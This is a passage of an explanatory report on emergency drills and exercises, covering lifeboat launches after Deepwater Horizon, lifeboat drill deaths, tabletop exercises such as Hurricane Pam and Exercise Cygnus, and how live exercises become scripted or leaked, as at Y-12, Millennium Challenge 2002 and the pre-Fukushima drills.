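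Boarding was also harder than in practice. The crew could not get an injured man's stretcher into the boat properly and had to take him off it. People did not know how to fasten the harnesses. The boats were built for occupants weighing 82.5 kilograms, but the average offshore worker weighs closer to 95. A boat filled to its rated capacity was therefore tighter than intended, which nobody would discover in a drill with four people aboard.

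Yet both lifeboats got away, carrying about a hundred people in total. The crew had launched the boats into the water in earlier drills, and the Coast Guard judged that this practice "proved critical".

The ten people left behind tried to use an inflatable liferaft, which had to be lowered to the sea by a davit, a crane-like arm. At first the davit would not swing out because a shackled rope was holding it back. When the raft went down, a line still tied it to the rig. The raft tipped through about 90 degrees and threw an injured man off his stretcher. On the water, nobody could find the raft's knife to cut the line, and company policy forbade people to carry their own. The master and two others, still on deck, jumped from heights of 15 metres or more. A rescue boat from the supply ship brought a knife and towed the raft clear.

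Crews had operated the davit every week, but investigators found no record that they had ever inflated a raft in a drill. The davit maker's and raft maker's instructions gave the steps in different orders, and only the raft maker's included a reminder to untie the line.

The contrast between the practised launch and the unpractised raft launch suggests that practice helped, but the comparison is unfair to the raft crew. They left last, in greater heat and thicker smoke, and a raft has no engine, air supply or cooling spray. Practice would probably have helped them untie the line and find the knife, but the raft would still not have been a good way to leave a burning rig.

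The Coast Guard concluded that fixed weekly drills had not prepared the crew to respond as if each drill were real, and recommended varying the day, hour and conditions. Musters would be easy to vary this way. American regulators already hold unannounced oil-spill exercises, and a surprise muster is hardly more dangerous than a planned one if it stops before anyone boards a lifeboat.

### What the rules require

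The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, requires every crew member to take part in an abandon-ship drill at least once a month. Crews must also launch each lifeboat and manoeuvre it in the water at least once every three months.

Mobile drilling rigs also have their own international code. The 1989 edition, which applied to the Deepwater Horizon, called for weekly drills in which the crew lowered at least one lifeboat as far as was reasonable and ran its engine. It also called for a launch into the water every three months. The 2009 edition dropped several detailed standards for these drills, including those on summoning everyone to their stations and checking their lifejackets. The Coast Guard warned that the change would probably add to confusion in real accidents.

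American regulations, as the Coast Guard described them in 2011, required weekly abandonment drills on mobile rigs and training with davit-launched rafts at least every four months. But a crew had to inflate and lower a raft only "when practicable", and because an inflated raft has to go back to specialists for repacking, a crew always has a reason to call it impracticable. The operator also needed an approved emergency evacuation plan, but the rules neither required exercises of the plan nor set standards for judging it.

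British law in 1992 specified how often offshore crews had to drill, what they had to practise and who had to attend, according to Hansard (1992). Regulations introduced in 1995 leave more of this to operators, who must test their emergency plans as often as appropriate. Operators can use this freedom to design better drills, but regulators may find it harder to prove that a poor programme breaks the rules.

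These rules mainly govern how often crews practise and which actions they perform. A rig can comply even if its muster takes twice as long as its refuge would last. To turn the muster into a performance test, the operator would have to compare the muster time with a limit from the safety case and record who was still missing when that limit was reached.

### Deaths in lifeboat drills

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reviewed about ten years of accident reports from merchant ships and found that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87 (*Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents*, 2001). All of these accidents happened during drills or tests. The review's table gives the number of injured as 80, apparently because it omits seven people listed as hurt in accidents with davits. Other accidents killed 73 seafarers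 in the same period, so lifeboat accidents caused 14 per cent of the 85 deaths, slightly less than the 16 per cent that MAIB states.

Hooks caused seven of the 12 deaths. A lifeboat usually hangs from one hook at each end, and if only one opens, that end drops and the other attachment often tears away. For ships built after 1 July 1986, SOLAS requires hooks that can open while carrying the boat's weight. These hooks avoid the difficulty the Ocean Ranger's lifeboats would have had in waves, but they can open while the boat is high above the water.

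MAIB found that this often happened because the crew had not reset the hook properly when they last recovered the boat. A rotating cam holds each hook shut. If the crew leaves the cam slightly short of its closed position, the boat's weight pushes on it with more leverage, and the hook can open on its own at any time before the boat next reaches the water. A drill can therefore leave the boat more dangerous than before, even if nobody is hurt and the crew returns the boat to its place.

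Crews also learned bad habits from drills. On many ships, short lines called tricing pennants pull the boat against the ship's side as it comes down. Before people board, the crew should rig heavier adjustable ropes, called bowsing tackles, to hold it there. The pennants are usually enough in a drill with only a launching crew aboard, so crews skipped the tackles, which are awkward to handle. But a full boat can overload the pennants, and if one breaks, the boat swings out while people are climbing in. Crews who skipped the tackles in drills were likely to skip them in an emergency too.

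Some faults appear only when a lifeboat moves. In one exercise, the end of a strap that lashes the boat in place caught on a bolt as the crew began to lower it. Somebody on deck freed the strap. In a real evacuation, the boat could have jammed partway down, full of people, with nobody left on deck to free the strap.

MAIB argued that the deaths had brought "no balancing payoff in lives saved", since nobody had reported using a lifeboat in an emergency during those ten years. It asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, to study whether ships still needed lifeboats. The question was fair, but ten years without a reported use are weak evidence that lifeboats are useless, because their benefit comes almost entirely from rare disasters. Nine years later, for example, two lifeboats carried about a hundred people off the Deepwater Horizon.

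Practice with people in the boat should be judged by how much it adds to practice with an empty one. As an invented example, suppose a rig has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to evacuate by lifeboat, and that regular launches with a crew aboard would save five lives in an evacuation. The expected benefit is 0.005 lives a year. With four launches a year, the practice saves more lives than it takes only if fewer than one launch in 800 kills somebody. Now suppose that lowering the boat empty, and practising boarding separately while it is secured, would provide four-fifths of the benefit. The extra benefit of having people aboard is then 0.001 lives a year, which outweighs the risk only if fewer than one launch in 4,000 kills somebody. The real values are unknown, but the second comparison should determine how crews train.

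### What changed after 2001

On 13 February 2001, less than two weeks after MAIB published its study, a drill on the container ship Nicolai Maersk in Auckland killed a crew member. The winch motor kept cutting out as the crew hoisted a lifeboat back into place. *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, a report by New Zealand's accident investigators, TAIC, describes how the crew worked the motor by hand from a switch box one deck below. This bypassed the safety switches, so the winch pulled the davit arms hard against their stops and the wires parted. The investigators wanted their report sent to the IMO to support the British work.

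A month later, an incorrectly assembled brake let a lifeboat winch run away on the research ship Marine Explorer, slightly injuring two people in the boat. MAIB's *Failure of lifeboat winch brake on research vessel Marine Explorer* recommended that the ship's owners generally keep people out of lifeboats during maintenance and other non-emergency work.

International rules later moved in the same direction. Since 2006, SOLAS has no longer required the assigned crew to be aboard every time a ship lowers its lifeboat for a drill. The crew can lower the boat empty, check that everything works and then board it on the water. Later amendments required shipowners to replace or modify unsafe release hooks by 2019 at the latest.

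Progress was slow, though. *Lifeboat imbroglio* (2008), in the magazine Seaways, traced how hooks had become more complicated as designers added safeguards, while accidents continued and seemed to get worse. In one accident described by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, nobody in the boat understood the release gear, and the crew couldn't read the languages of the manual or the notices. Drills still injure people in other ways. In August 2018, two crew members fell from a ferry's rescue boat during drills in British Columbia, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18P0257*.

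Lowering lifeboats empty is safer, but it provides weaker evidence of emergency capability. The drill shows that the winch, wires and davit can handle an empty boat that day, but not whether the crew can launch from inside with seventy people aboard, as they would have to if the deck above them were on fire. MAIB also pointed out that masters, for sound reasons, choose good weather for launches, so the limits of boats and crews in rough seas remain unknown.

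### Simulators and fading skills

A simulator can supply most of what a safe drill leaves out. Trainees can steer a simulated lifeboat away from a burning rig in six-metre waves at night, with the master missing, and try again ten minutes later if they hit a leg of the rig. Every trainee can face identical waves, so their scores are comparable, unlike those from launches at sea. A crew could also make dozens of attempts in a week, enough for a useful estimate of how often it fails in the simulator.

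It is hard to know how far simulator scores carry over to the sea. Suppose researchers train one group in a simulator and another in real boats in a harbour, then test both groups in the simulator. If the simulator group does better, its members may be better at handling lifeboats, or they may just know the simulator's controls. Testing both groups in real boats would distinguish between these explanations, but such a test is safe only in calm weather, when simulator training matters least. For a launch in a storm, the best available evidence will probably remain indirect, showing that people who do well in simulated storms also do well in real boats in moderate waves, and that the simulated boat moves much as measurements indicate a real one would.

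A simulator cannot easily reproduce a launch in which the coxswain is cold, seasick and afraid, and seventy frightened people are shouting behind them. A simulated hook also opens when it should unless a programmer has added a fault, whereas the hooks in MAIB's study failed because of corroded cables and badly set cams. A high simulator score is therefore good evidence that a coxswain knows the procedure and can make sensible decisions under time pressure, but it does not show whether the rig's own lifeboat will launch.

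Skills also fade between practice sessions. Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland taught novices to evacuate a simulated offshore platform, tested them again six to nine months later, and found that they had forgotten some of what they had learned. Novices who have never worked offshore may forget faster than people who walk the same corridors every day, but even those workers may seldom touch a lifeboat's release handle.

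The intervals in the rules thus also assume that crews remember what they practised until the next drill. If a crew launches its lifeboat every three months and an emergency can come at any time, it will come on average about six weeks after the last launch, and sometimes nearly three months after. Many workers will have missed that launch because they were ashore. A score taken straight after instruction is weak evidence of how they would perform in the emergency.

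The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M06L0063* describes a 2006 drill that began with an officer on deck explaining step by step how to release the boat. The officer then asked the participants whether they had understood, and they said yes. For most of them, it was their first practical abandon-ship drill on that ship since joining.

To find out what a crew retains, an operator should score each person's first attempt just before their next refresher is due, with no coaching beforehand. A simulator can safely test how well they release and steer the lifeboat. To test the boat itself, engineers can lower it with weights in place of people, then check that both hooks are fully closed, ideally with a second person confirming. The muster should include the whole crew, including drillers and contractors like those excused on the Deepwater Horizon, and the crew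 should not choose when it happens.

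## Tabletop exercises and what happens to their findings

Officials cannot stage a city flood or an epidemic for practice the way a rig's crew can lower a real lifeboat, so they rehearse such emergencies mostly by talking, in tabletop exercises or similar workshops and simulated meetings. These exercises are good at exposing confusion about who decides what. Exposing this confusion helps only if somebody corrects the faults and the scenario resembles the emergency that comes.

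### How a tabletop exercise works

FEMA's doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, applies the same cycle to a discussion as to a live exercise. FEMA asks planners to derive objectives from an organisation's priorities. Each objective should be narrow enough for the notes to show whether participants met it. "Improve coordination" is too vague, whereas "settle who can close the town's water intake, and on what evidence" is about right. The planners then write a scenario that forces participants to make that decision, along with a few injects and questions for the facilitator.

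In an invented tabletop exercise, a tanker overturns at 2:00 and spills solvent into a river six kilometres upstream of a town's water intake. The river flows at two kilometres an hour, so the solvent will reach the intake at 5:00. The water company's operations director, the county's public health officer and a fire commander meet to discuss how they would respond. In the first inject (a scripted update), a fire crew reports a strong smell and a half-empty tanker. In the second, the laboratory says it can't identify the chemical before 6:00.

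The facilitator asks who orders the intake closed. The director says the company would close it as soon as the health officer ordered it. The health officer says she can only advise, and had assumed the company would act on its own. Each organisation's plan makes sense separately, but when the two are combined, nobody is responsible for the decision.

A good facilitator keeps the discussion on this disagreement instead of letting someone say they would sort it out during a real emergency. The note-taker should record both answers as the participants gave them, because a polite consensus ten minutes later can hide the original confusion. Evaluators then record the fault and an improvement plan in the after-action report. In this case, the plan might let the company's shift manager close the intake on suspicion alone, and give the director until 1 March to change the procedure.

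Suppose the director says that she would ring the shift manager, who would close the valve, and the discussion moves on. On the night of a real emergency, the shift manager is in the pump hall and can't hear the telephone, and nobody has turned the valve for six years. Even an excellent facilitator won't discover either fault by discussion, because an action at the table succeeds as soon as somebody describes it. Describing the whole response also takes about 20 seconds, while carrying it out might take an hour of the three available. The facilitator can fix part of this by putting a telephone on the table and asking the director to dial, which turns that step into a drill.

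### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days in Louisiana working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) calls it a tabletop exercise. It was also a set of planning workshops, because the organisers had only about six weeks and used the scenario to write a plan, rather than following the usual order of writing a plan and then testing it. The fullest account is *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the report on Hurricane Katrina by the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006).

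In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people need evacuating after the storm, and hospital generators fail or run out of fuel before anyone can move the patients. Hurricane Katrina caused much of this 13 months after the exercise. The scenario's estimate of 67,000 deaths was far too high for Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people, but preparing for the larger number would hardly have left planners worse off.

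The organisers had first proposed 14 topics. FEMA thought this too expensive, so state officials dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. Officials later explained that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, and that nobody had done much work on what came afterwards. The choice was defensible on a small budget, but evacuation was still an unsolved problem. A FEMA regional office had reported in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own.

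The July workshops produced a 120-page draft plan, which the organisers had always expected to finish in further sessions. FEMA postponed the next one, due in September 2004, because it couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel. By August 2005 it had committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The session on transport did not take place until late July 2005. Its participants judged transport planning "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The participants' timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm, although one FEMA official thought the evacuation would take 5,000 buses a day. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a hasty draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina came ashore.

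What happened next is fairly good evidence that the discussions were useful and that leaving them unfinished did harm. Rescue crews saved thousands of people using a method from the workshops, which called for carrying people from the floodwater to dry ground and then to medical centres. But the transport plan barely existed, and many of those rescued spent days on patches of dry ground without food or water because there were no vehicles to take them further. Comparing the rescue and transport plans isn't quite fair, since transport was probably the harder problem and a finished plan would not have produced drivers by itself.

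The contractor's chief executive told the senators that the unfinished plan still saved lives, but that nobody had trained on it or exercised it before Katrina. Both points seem right. Senator Susan Collins, in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), put more weight on the delay, which kept the project from producing more planning documents before they were needed. Hurricanes also got little attention in exercises across the country. According to PBS (2006), only two of the more than 200 homeland security exercises on the official list for 2004 were hurricane drills.

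### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

In October 2016, the British government tested its preparations for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials and staff from six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) classes it as a command post exercise. It was more demanding than a tabletop exercise because participants worked from their usual offices, telephoned each other and met in real time, but they did not move any patients or open any wards. The Department of Health had held a tabletop exercise called Cygnet two months earlier to prepare for it.

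Cygnus began in the seventh week of a fictional pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England found the command structures sound, but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Some organisations named in the national strategy no longer existed. Participants made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without considering how the public might react.

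The format probably hid other shortages. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, in which councils and emergency services plan together, took part. One participant noted that Public Health England's emergency managers attended all the participating forums in their area, but in a real pandemic they would have had more forums to cover than people.

The report listed 22 detailed lessons, and ministers set up a board to carry out the work, with an initial deadline of early 2018. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that the cabinet subcommittee that had ordered the work did not meet again after February 2017, and that the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. It also found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, when Covid-19 was already widespread.

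Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) records that, four months later, the government told Parliament it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each of them. Both statements can be true, because starting work on a recommendation counts as acting on it. Some of the work was useful. For example, officials had drafted an influenza bill after Cygnus and quickly adapted it into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But only eight corrections were completed, and a reader needs that number to judge whether faults still exist.

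Several witnesses told the Inquiry that officials had paused pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The choice is easy to understand, since only the departure had a date. One former minister argued that the no-deal work had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could change jobs. The Inquiry accepts some benefits, but points out that the board's work was already running late and would have missed its deadline anyway.

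The Inquiry also blames complicated lines of responsibility, rapid staff turnover and secrecy. An internal submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that the health department, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and Public Health England had declined every request to release the Cygnus report. The association representing local councils obtained it only in 2020, after another body went to court. Councils and care home owners therefore couldn't ask why nobody had dealt with the shortage of social care.

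Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured to learn that a board existed to deal with the Cygnus findings. His reaction shows how people can mistake a process for correcting faults for the correction itself. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". British ministers did not have to answer to an outside body for correcting the faults, whereas the American nuclear regulator can eventually shut a plant if the surrounding state leaves serious faults uncorrected.

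### When the scenario is the wrong one

Even if officials had completed all 22 lessons, Britain would have lacked much of what it needed in early 2020. Cygnus considered only influenza, which the Inquiry calls a fundamental flaw. The planners also started the exercise in week seven, skipping the period in which a government might still stop a disease from spreading. Before Covid-19, no exercise in any of the four UK nations had tested a lockdown, mass contact tracing or mass testing.

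The choice of influenza was defensible, because it topped the government's register of risks and nobody in 2016 could have known which virus would come next. The late start is harder to defend, because ministers would also have had to discuss borders, tracing and isolation if the influenza scenario had begun with the first cases. Hancock made a similar criticism of the 2011 national influenza strategy, which he said aimed to cope with a disaster instead of preventing one. He considered this a bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. His argument holds, although he had an interest in blaming a document that he inherited and was himself responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic.

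In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held an exercise with a scenario closer to Covid-19. Exercise Alice dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and whether Britain should isolate people at home, in hotels or by force. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison.

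Alice had a fairly good but small scenario, while Cygnus had a large and realistic one for a different emergency, an influenza pandemic. The problems Alice found were not corrected, and neither were most of those Cygnus found. The two failures need different remedies. Better tracking of corrective actions would have helped with Alice, but it could not have added contact tracing to the lessons from Cygnus, which was set in week seven of the pandemic. According to the Inquiry, nobody in the department or Public Health England compared the two exercises and asked how the country might slow a new disease on a pandemic scale.

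A finding helps only if it matters in the emergency that comes and officials have already corrected it. If half of an exercise's findings matter, and officials correct a third of all findings regardless of which will matter, only a sixth will help. The half is invented, but the third is close to Cygnus's completion rate of eight in 22. Organisations can count their corrected findings but usually can't tell which will matter, so they may be tempted to judge an exercise programme by that count alone.

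The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if governments had held better exercises and acted on the results. This is plausible but hard to prove, because someone writing after a pandemic can easily pick out the warnings that came true. The evidence is strongest for faults that exercises had repeatedly exposed since 2003, such as the lack of spare capacity in health and social care, because officials could notice those without hindsight.

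The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to later waves. It calls for outside experts to challenge the planners' assumptions, and for governments to publish a report within three months and an action plan within six. It also recommends that governments stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case" scenario for each risk.

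### Exercise Pegasus

The government's next large test, Exercise Pegasus, corrected the late start. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), a minister describes three main exercise days in September and October 2025, which covered the emergence of a disease, its containment and efforts to limit its effects. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took part. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

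The main publication to come out of Pegasus so far is the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* of March 2026, which uses early findings from the exercise and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, lists among its measures larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft bill that covers several kinds of pandemic. These are much closer to what Britain lacked in 2020 than anything in the Cygnus lessons. The early findings reached a national strategy within five months, which is a good sign.

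The department plans to publish its full report in winter 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) puts the end of the live phases at 5 November 2025. If the Inquiry's three months run from that date, the report was due in early February 2026 and will be at least ten months late. People who have to act on the findings, such as care home managers, need them soon after the exercise. Even if the exercise doesn't end until the recovery phase does, as the government could argue, the department could have published a separate report on the first three phases. Until the full report appears, outsiders can't check how many of the faults the new strategy addresses.

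The minister also said that lessons from this one virus would apply to a range of diseases. Officials made the same claim for the 2011 strategy, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". The claim is more believable this time, because the exercise included the early stages that any pandemic would go through. The same officials could test it in an afternoon by discussing a virus that spreads through the air before people feel ill, and noting which of their decisions would change.

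### Why tabletop exercises are still worth holding

The best argument for tabletop exercises is that they are cheap enough to cover many scenarios. An organisation that can afford only one full-scale exercise has to guess which emergency to rehearse. For the same money, it could probably discuss a dozen and look for weaknesses that recur. Nuclear security inspectors already use tabletop drills this way, to find the attacks worth staging. Discussion is also safe, unlike launching a lifeboat, and it can cover events that nobody could stage.

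Senior people are also more likely to attend tabletop exercises. A health secretary can't spend a week in a field exercise, but one chaired a simulated crisis meeting in Cygnus. Their presence matters because they are often the only people who can correct faults in authority. In the water intake example, the operations director could have settled the question before leaving the room.

However, attendance does not ensure that findings are discussed or acted on. When the cabinet subcommittee discussed pandemic influenza four months after Cygnus, with the prime minister present, nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The subcommittee agreed to look at keeping non-essential workers at home, more radical ways to slow transmission, and a wider range of scenarios, but the board then left all three out of its work plan.

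Because tabletop exercises are cheap to run, they also make it easy to revisit old findings. A facilitator could open each exercise with the unfinished actions from the last one and ask the person responsible for each to show what has changed. If that person presents a new procedure, the facilitator can ask someone who missed the earlier exercise to use it. The note-taker should record a fault as uncorrected if a board is still looking into it.

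## How exercises come to be scripted

Organisers can make a live exercise almost as easy to pass as a tabletop exercise, even though people have to carry out their actions instead of describing them. Often nobody intends to cheat. Organisers announce the date so that staff can plan their week, offer a hint when play stalls, and leave out anything awkward to simulate. If they make enough of these choices, hardly anyone could fail the exercise.

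### How a weak crew comes to pass

Crews can get help before the exercise begins. Managers who know the date can repair equipment and cancel leave. This is a form of preconditioning, which means specially preparing people or equipment so that the result no longer reflects their normal state. If the scenario leaks, staff can rehearse one response instead of mastering the full range they might need. Managers may also pick their best crew, although whoever was on shift would have to handle a real emergency.

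During the exercise, a controller may prompt the crew to take a step it has forgotten. Evaluators may let participants declare that they have closed a valve, so nobody discovers whether it is stuck. If the exercise starts badly, organisers may restart it and count only the second attempt.

The standard can also be too low. Planners may choose objectives because they expect the organisation to meet them, and an organisation that grades itself may explain a failure away.

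Suppose a weak crew must complete four steps to pass, and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Without help, it would pass about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴).

| Change to the test | Assumed effect | Weak crew's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% chance at each step | 13% |
| Advance notice | Chance at each step rises to 70% | 24% |
| Leaked scenario | Chance at each step rises to 90% | 66% |
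| Hand-picked crew | A good crew, with a 98% chance at each step, takes its place | 92% (the good crew's chance) |
| Prompting | The crew gets a second try at any step it misses | 50% |
| Declared action | Evaluators accept one step on the crew's word | 22% |
| Restart | The crew may repeat the whole test once | 24% |
| Easy objectives | Planners drop two of the four steps | 36% |
| Self-grading | Managers explain away one failure in three | 42% |

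Small concessions add up quickly in the table. If evaluators accept one step as declared, a controller prompts the crew on the other three, and the organisers allow one restart, the weak crew passes 83 per cent of the time. The good crew nearly always passes with the same help, so a pass hardly distinguishes the two. These figures follow from the assumptions, so they don't show which mechanism matters most in practice.

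### Guards who saw the attacks beforehand

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. A live mock attack there cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the simulations. The best-documented leak occurred before the live test on 26 June 2003. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) gives the fullest account.

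The computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks, but they won all four. The site's federal manager grew suspicious and started an inquiry, which led to the Inspector General's investigation. The day before the test, two of the guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. According to testimony, word of the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower-ranking guards after the first attack.

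The Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. He did not establish that the guards would otherwise have lost. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, and the live test could have shown this had there been no leak. The leak therefore left both the guards' ability and the accuracy of the simulations unknown. A planner who trusted the four wins might have changed an accurate simulation to match them.

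Inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar practices at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. They said that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones, and kept armed relief staff on standby, who could add six or seven defenders to a shift. They also said that trucks had been parked where defenders could shoot from behind them, and that some guards had disabled the laser sensors used to register hits, either by removing the batteries or by smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors.

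This evidence is weaker than the evidence about June 2003, because the inspectors found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied passing on secret information. They said that the company trained its guards hardest at the site's most vulnerable points, which testers also attacked, so a guard might mistake good training for a leak. That could explain some of the training, but not the use of standby guards, which a Wackenhut official had recently acknowledged, or guards' tampering with sensors years earlier, which one of the two employees knew about.

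Y-12 had another leak nine years later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) records that, after intruders breached the site's security in July 2012, the Energy Department ordered a full inspection that included tests of the guards' knowledge and skills. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, a news report on the review, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". Employees said that they hadn't noticed the heading, which identified the document as the test key, and that nobody had intended to cheat. The inspectors found the claim about intent questionable but could not disprove it. The email had not specifically told its recipient to keep the test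 secret, so carelessness may explain part of what happened. Whether or not anyone meant to cheat, a score earned with the answers in hand does not show what the guards know.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

At Y-12, those being tested received help mainly before the test. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game involving about 13,500 American troops, changed the test after one side began to lose.

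The US Joint Forces Command ran the game that summer, with both live forces and computer simulations, to assess its own concept of "rapid decisive operations". Blue was the American side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the forces of Red, a fictional state on the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, who headed the command, promised reporters beforehand that this was "free play" and that Red could win, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

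Van Riper saw Blue's fleet gathering in the Gulf, received an ultimatum, and struck first. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an online encyclopedia article, states that cruise missiles sank 16 warships and that the organisers then suspended the game and restored all of Blue's forces. Van Riper gives a slightly different account in his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002, declassified by the Pentagon in 2024). He writes that the organisers' control group let four losses stand, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, although a retired naval officer had assessed the damage as much heavier.

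The one technical reason to revise the losses was a simulation fault that had stopped Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, his count of ships lost fell by only one. Van Riper wrote that the control group had instead worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's forces. Blue had to land real troops on a fixed timetable, and Red's air defences were in the way. Controllers told Red's units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. If that did not clear a path, the controllers would turn off the remaining defences. A week later Blue couldn't gather enough strength to take four defended islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's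 commander, and the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper told Army Times that the game "simply became a scripted exercise". He complained that Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt, and that the later results were therefore poor evidence about the concept.

Kernan replied at a September briefing that Millennium Challenge had been "first and foremost" an experiment, according to *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a critical but partly sympathetic blog. An experiment may need to reach its later stages even if one side has already lost. Van Riper himself recorded practical reasons that the control group gave for its limits. It had too few people to run full operations at night, and live events had to happen on particular dates. It refused his request to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft,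 because real operations had left the computer handling Blue's deployment short of memory.

Kernan's reply justifies continuing the exercise after the ships sank. Sending everyone home would have been absurd, and paratroopers can learn from a jump whichever side is winning. But his reply does not make the later stages good evidence that the concept would beat a capable enemy. The command did not claim that those stages were entirely free. In its own report, quoted in the encyclopedia article, it acknowledged constraints on Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Van Riper was hardly neutral, since the organisers had taken away his victory, but he and the command agreed that the outcome was scripted.

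The trouble began in the planning, when the command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Success did not include rejecting it, so almost any result could meet the objective. The command had also developed the concept it was assessing, and its control group decided what counted as a loss.

### Japanese drills before Fukushima

A drill can also be easy because its planners leave out the conditions that would defeat the plan. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident, found that the government's nuclear drills had not assumed a severe accident or a "complex disaster", in which a nuclear accident coincides with something like an earthquake. A 2007 earthquake in Niigata had made the second omission obvious, but the nuclear regulator, NISA, still treated such disasters as unlikely. As the drills grew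 larger they "lost substance", and the commission concluded that officials performed them "for cosmetic purposes".

The commission's claim about severe accidents needs some qualification. A 2002 national drill at the Oi plant assumed a damaged reactor core and a leak, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear disaster drill held in Fukui* (2002). The 2008 drill took place at Fukushima Daiichi. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *FY2008 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (2008) summarises the scenario, in which Unit 3 lost its water supply and emergency cooling, and radioactive material escaped from the site.

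These scenarios were called severe, but a release of radioactive material is fairly easy to manage in a drill if the telephones and instruments work. In March 2011 the earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, left its operators without instruments, and disabled the local emergency centre. The commission found that the manual for severe accidents could be followed only if staff could still read the reactor's instruments, so a drill in which the instruments worked could not reveal the flaw.

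Fukushima prefecture's November 2010 drill resembled the real accident, except that its script included a recovery. Matsumoto, in *Perception, Participation, and Effect of Nuclear Emergency Response Drills*, describes a scenario in which Fukushima Daiichi lost outside power and, the next day, a reactor lost its cooling. The emergency ended when an emergency diesel generator came back on. Less than four months after the drill, the tsunami flooded diesel generators at the plant.

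Few residents took part in these drills. In 2003 the planners expected 25 people from one district of the nearby town of Naraha and 10 to 15 from each participating district of neighbouring Tomioka. One resident recalled drills for "not-so-severe" accidents, in which a loudspeaker message simply called people to a meeting place. Organisers had thus tested neither a severe accident nor a large evacuation, even though this was the prefecture's twentieth drill.

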